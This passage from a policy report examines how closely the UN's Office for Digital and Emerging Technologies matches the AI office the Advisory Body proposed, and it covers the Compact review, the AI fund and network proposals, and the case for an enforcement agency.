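ODET also hosts the AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia, which is why the office has a third location there. The lab connects organisations working on AI governance and shares practical lessons among them.

The larger plans came from Guterres. At the Dialogue he announced a pledge on child safety and a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building, and he pressed for a Global Fund for AI. Schoemaker reported that by September countries had nominated centres for the network in more than twenty places, while the fund, with a $3 billion target, was still a proposal.

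### The 2027 review

The General Assembly will review the Compact at a high-level meeting during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. It will work from a progress report by the Secretary-General. ODET will probably draft that report because its duties include supporting the Compact's follow-up, so it would be helping to assess its own work.

States have yet to settle how much the review should cover. The President of the General Assembly appoints co-facilitators, and Schoemaker argues that their choice of scope could matter more than any later vote. A narrow review would assess only the Compact's own paragraphs, while a wide one would also examine how the Compact fits with arrangements outside the UN, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries led by China founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Schoemaker prefers a wide review because countries with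 little bargaining power have no say in groups they cannot join. Schoemaker works for the UN's university, which takes part in the Digital Cooperation Fund, and so has some professional interest in a larger role for the UN. The argument about membership still holds, since only the UN gives all 193 states a seat.

In resolution 80/173, the Assembly already encouraged states to use the review to consider whether WSIS and the Compact fit together, which reopens the dispute over duplication. Resolution 79/325 also lets states use the review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms, so even a narrow review could change ODET's main AI work.

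Before then, the second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the review. Reaching them is harder than writing a summary because governments have to agree on the result.

Guterres will not be in office for any of this. His successor takes over on 1 January 2027, exactly two years after ODET opened. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes building on the Panel's report and Guterres's AI initiatives as a key task for the next Secretary-General. Schoemaker warns that the scope of the review may be fixed before the new Secretary-General arrives.

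## Is ODET the AI office that the Advisory Body asked for?

ODET matches only part of the Advisory Body's design for a UN AI office. It has the reporting line, small size and outreach role that the experts wanted. But it covers all digital technology, and other organisations lead much of the work that the AI office was meant to support. Member states had also begun negotiating an office of their own months before the Advisory Body published its plan.

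### What the experts recommended

Recommendation 7 of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) is an AI office in the Secretariat that reports to the Secretary-General. The experts wanted it to be "light and agile in organization" and to draw on existing UN entities wherever possible. They gave it three tasks:

- to support their six other proposals: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for building AI skills and capacity and, "to the extent required", a global fund and a framework for AI training data;
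- to reach out to companies, civil society and academia on emerging AI issues;
- to advise the Secretary-General on AI and coordinate with the rest of the UN, so that the whole system could respond together.

The experts added that some staff could come on loan from bodies such as ITU, UNESCO, UNCTAD and the UN's human rights office. The proposed office would focus on civilian uses of AI.

The Advisory Body's reasons were mostly practical. One office could support the panel, the dialogue and the other projects more cheaply than several separate organisations. An office close to the Secretary-General would have connections across the UN without belonging to any one agency, which mattered because AI was likely to affect every agency's work. The Secretariat also had funding and administrative rules that states had already agreed.

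The Advisory Body set no staff number or budget, but it suggested a long list of work for the first year. The office would help recruit the panel and run the dialogue, starting with risk thresholds and safety frameworks in different countries. It would design the global fund and aim to pay for the first projects within six months. It would also write a classification of AI risks and a review of AI policy worldwide, report to states every quarter, and lead a steering committee with ITU, UNCTAD and UNESCO. ODET left some of this work undone, but none of it was required. The list does show that the experts expected a "light" office to do a lot of work with few staff.

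### How ODET compares

| Feature | The Advisory Body's design | ODET | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Secretary-General | Secretary-General | Met |
| Size | Light and agile | Six regular-budget posts approved for 2025 | Met |
| Staffing | Existing UN resources first, with some staff on secondment | Posts converted from the Envoy's office; ITU and UNESCO staff share some secretariat work | Partly met |
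| Subject | AI alone | All digital and emerging technologies | Not met |
| Civilian focus | Civilian uses of AI | The Compact, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue all exclude military uses | Met |
| Outreach | Companies, civil society and academia | The same groups, as well as governments | Met |
| Advice | To the Secretary-General, on AI | To the UN's senior leaders, on AI and other technologies | Met |
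| Coordination | One UN response on AI | Facilitation, alongside other coordination groups | Partly met |
| Support for the six other proposals | All six, with two only as required | Major role in the Panel and the Dialogue, smaller role in the fund and the network, little visible role in standards or data | Partly met |

UN ODET's *Who we are* lists advice on AI among the office's tasks, but outsiders rarely see advice to UN leaders, so "met" here means only that ODET has this duty, not that it performs it well. There is more public evidence for outreach, where the Advisory Body specifically wanted partnerships with organisations outside the UN. In July 2026, for example, ODET and the African Telecommunications Union announced joint work on AI skills and digital public infrastructure, according to UN ODET's *News and Resources*.

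Whether ODET's staffing matches what the Advisory Body asked for is a close call. The United Nations budget committee, the ACABQ, listed no secondments in Guterres's plan. Converting the Envoy's posts did use existing resources, as the Advisory Body had asked. But an official on loan from ITU would know the agency and have colleagues there to call on, which could help ODET coordinate with an agency it cannot give orders to. The joint secretariats for the Panel and the Dialogue provide some of this benefit. Agencies that are losing staff to budget cuts may not want to lend any to ODET.

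On coordination, the experts wanted the UN "to speak with one voice" on AI. The dispute over UNGIS and ODET suggests that it does not yet do so. The closest match to the proposed steering committee is probably the working group that ODET and ITU co-chair, though it covers more than AI. This seems to be the working group on digital technologies that the ACABQ's report places under a committee of 34 entities, which Guterres set up to oversee the Pact for the Future.

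The clearest difference is that ODET covers digital and emerging technologies in general, not only AI, although a smaller AI unit has been taking shape inside the office since 2025. In May 2025 Spain gave ODET €3 million for work on AI governance, according to *Spain signs agreement with the UN to establish a division* (2025), by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. That is about twice what the General Assembly approved for ODET's entire first year. The ministry said that over two years the unit, in Valencia, would research AI standards and policies, classify risks and support the secretariats of UN initiatives.

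The unit became the AI Governance for Humanity Lab. Ana García Robles, a Spanish telecommunications engineer, heads the lab, which reports to ODET (La Moncloa's *Spanish national Ana García Robles to head the UN's AI Governance* (2026)). The lab opened on 28 May 2026 with two days of expert workshops, four in all, on how to make different countries' AI rules work together and how companies apply governance frameworks. According to UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026), work on the first subject was to produce a white paper for governments, with a map of existing approaches and options for cooperation, in time for the Dialogue in Geneva.

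This is close to the worldwide policy review on the Advisory Body's list, and the Lab works only on AI. In both respects, the Lab is more like the office proposed in Recommendation 7 than ODET as a whole is. But it does not report directly to the Secretary-General, and it depends on a donor for its funding. The Assembly moved ODET's core staff onto the regular budget partly to end that kind of dependence, so the Lab's funding is less secure than theirs.

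### What happened to the other four proposals

States took up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in the Compact, but they treated the Advisory Body's other four proposals less directly.

The Advisory Body proposed an AI standards exchange that would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps. Technology companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel would take part. The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards bodies by June 2024, up from three in 2018, but those bodies had no agreed definitions of basic terms such as "fairness" and "transparency".

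In the Compact, states asked standards bodies to work together on compatible AI standards. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* credits the Compact with proposing the exchange, but the Advisory Body's slides on the Compact, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, mention only the call to collaborate. IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, credits the Advisory Body's report instead (IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* (2025)). IEEE's account fits the original proposal better.

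The standards organisations ITU, ISO and IEC proposed a database of AI standards in October 2024 and presented it in July 2025. It now gives access to more than 870 standards and related publications, including some still in development, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. Users can search by industry and follow links to the publications. ITU planned for a committee of the contributing standards bodies to oversee the database.

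The database provides much of the register, but judging standards is harder than listing them, and a committee of standards bodies would be reviewing its own members' work. However, ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the three organisations promised to consider the social effects of standards, study their connection with human rights and include a wider community. ODET's visible role is small. ITU lists Gill as a speaker on the panel that presented the database.

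The experts wanted a **capacity development network** of centres around the world, ideally one or two in each region, to train officials and share computing power and data. The AI office would handle strategy and partnerships and help arrange access to computing. The Advisory Body's slides do not list the network among the proposals that states took up in the Compact.

The idea of a network returned in a report that states had requested on funding. In July 2025, the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) invited countries to create centres and offer them to a UN-supported network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted the idea at a General Assembly event that ODET supported (Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*). The Saudi newspaper Okaz traces the network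 to cooperation between Kenya, the Saudi data and AI authority and a UNESCO-backed centre in Riyadh.

Supporters of the network held a launch session at the AI summit in India, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, and it formally began in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Its members come from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean (Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026)). National centres do most of the work, while ODET has helped recruit members and promote the network. This is fairly close to the original plan for the office to connect centres rather than run them. Sharing computing power will be harder than sharing advice, because the centres that have it must pay for it.

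The Advisory Body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning that every country would have at least basic access to skills, computing and data. States did not agree to create one, but in paragraph 63 of the Compact they asked Guterres for voluntary financing options that took the recommendation into account. ODET led this work for the UN, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

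In the resulting report, the Secretary-General sorted countries into five tiers by AI capacity. Countries in the lowest tier have little computing power, unreliable electricity and internet access, and usually no national AI strategy. He estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of them up one tier in two to four years. At that next tier, universities or government bodies have basic computing and are testing early uses of AI.

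Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Technology companies could voluntarily contribute 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion a year would take $2 trillion of transactions, so the largest companies would need to join. Guterres also suggested bonds that donors would repay over time, and debt relief for countries that invest the savings in AI capacity.

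In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion for the fund, in remarks published by the United Nations. The fund was still a proposal that September, so nobody was running it yet. ODET has done the design work that Recommendation 7 gave to the AI office, but the experts had hoped projects would be funded within six months of the office opening.

The Advisory Body proposed a data framework that would set common principles for AI training data, including standards for recording where data comes from and model agreements for sharing it across borders. It suggested that an agency such as the UN's trade law commission start the work. States instead set up a UNCTAD-supported working group on data governance in general. The group's report is due by the end of the General Assembly session that runs to September 2027.

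The ACABQ's report shows how modest that support was at first. Guterres had asked for a specialist to help the group with research in 2025 and 2026, but the committee recommended waiting until 2026. The amount the Assembly approved for 2025 matches the request for members' travel and meeting costs, which leaves nothing for the specialist. ODET has no evident role in running the group. Of the four proposals, this one has changed the most, because training data is now at most one topic in a much wider discussion.

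### Did Recommendation 7 lead to ODET?

ODET is probably not the AI office that the Advisory Body asked for. According to CADE, the Compact's first draft had already recommended a dedicated office in April 2024, five months before the Advisory Body published Recommendation 7.

The idea of an office could have reached negotiators earlier, but the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* of December 2023 is an unlikely source. The body's experts later said they had used it to set out principles and possible functions for AI governance, and had advised against concentrating on which institution to copy. They also briefed member states in March and April 2024, but there is no public record of what, if anything, they said about an office.

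Paragraph 63 of the Compact is better evidence because it refers by name to the Advisory Body's recommendation for a global fund, so negotiators knew about at least one of the body's proposals before they adopted the text. They could have cited the Advisory Body in paragraph 72 too, but there they asked for an office to coordinate digital cooperation and did not mention AI.

Later UN accounts are consistent with this. The UN press release announcing ODET credits the Compact and does not mention the Advisory Body. When officials defended the office before the ACABQ, they traced it to Guterres's 2018 strategy, the 2019 panel and the 2020 Road Map. The main evidence against it is the Advisory Body's slide presentation, which puts paragraph 72 under a heading about recommendations that states had taken up. But the slide describes an office for digital cooperation, not one for AI.

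The two plans look alike at least partly because the same people worked on both. Gill was a member of the Advisory Body, and his office supported both the Body and the work on the Compact. Both plans would also have kept a technology office close to the Secretary-General, which suited Gill's office.

Recommendation 7 seems to have had more influence after ODET opened. When Spain made its contribution, Gill said the money would help advance the Advisory Body's recommendations, and ODET says the Lab has the same purpose. ODET would probably exist without Recommendation 7, but its AI work might look different.

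### One digital office or an AI office?

The Advisory Body, co-chaired by Carme Artigas and James Manyika, is the main named advocate of an office dedicated to AI. Its report was a majority consensus, so some members may not have supported that proposal. Guterres proposed the office with a more general remit and is the main named advocate of that version.

The first argument for a dedicated office is that, as the Advisory Body found, many UN entities worked on some aspect of AI but none covered the whole subject. The Advisory Body also expected AI to change quickly and affect every field, and it pointed out that Canada, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and others had already set up AI institutes or offices. A specialist office could also develop knowledge that a general one might lack. For example, comparing how countries set risk thresholds for advanced AI takes different skills from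 helping a government build a digital identity system. The argument has become stronger as AI has moved to the centre of governance debates worldwide, which Hickok and colleagues say happened during Guterres's time in office.

One argument for a general office is that AI depends on other technology. A country without reliable electricity, internet access or usable data will gain little from advice on AI alone, and countries in the Secretary-General's lowest tier are in roughly that position. Schoemaker likewise treats connectivity, data use, digital public infrastructure, cyber security and AI as connected parts of the Compact's review. The officials' arguments about small delegations and future technologies also support a general office.

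ODET's record so far supports the general model in one respect, since AI has become the office's most prominent work despite its broad mandate. The office's small size is probably a bigger constraint than the breadth of its mandate. Six people working only on AI would still have struggled with the Advisory Body's list for the first year. But the broad mandate does leave less time for AI, because ODET's few regular-budget staff must also cover open-source software, digital public infrastructure and the rest of the Compact.

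### Why the office has no power to regulate

ODET's lack of enforcement powers is consistent with Recommendation 7. Guterres had asked the Advisory Body to consider a new international agency for AI, but the experts decided not to recommend one yet. They wrote that nobody had so far made the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce rules, and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

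They did say that if the risks grew, such an agency could set safety standards, monitor AI systems that threatened international peace or human rights, investigate incidents, check that states kept their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

The best-known model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully if they accept safeguards against making weapons. The experts doubted that this bargain could easily be applied to AI. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build, hard to hide and need specific materials, which governments largely control. AI is spread across companies and countries, and its military uses may be cheap and easy to conceal.

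Other models rely less on inspectors. In civil aviation, countries can restrict market access for those that do not meet international safety standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, is not based on a treaty. It relies on reviews by other members and the damage a bad review does to a country's reputation.

The experts named three developments that could justify a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. They also warned that states might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear. In the meantime, the scientific panel could watch for these developments, and governments could use the policy dialogue to share information about serious incidents.

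The Scientific Panel's first thematic brief, on AI agents and the loss of human control, concerns the first of these developments. The Advisory Body wrote of the "prospect" of uncontrollable systems, not their arrival, so the brief gives states a good reason to reopen the question of an agency. ODET can help the Panel deliver such warnings, but under the Advisory Body's plan only member states can decide to start negotiations.
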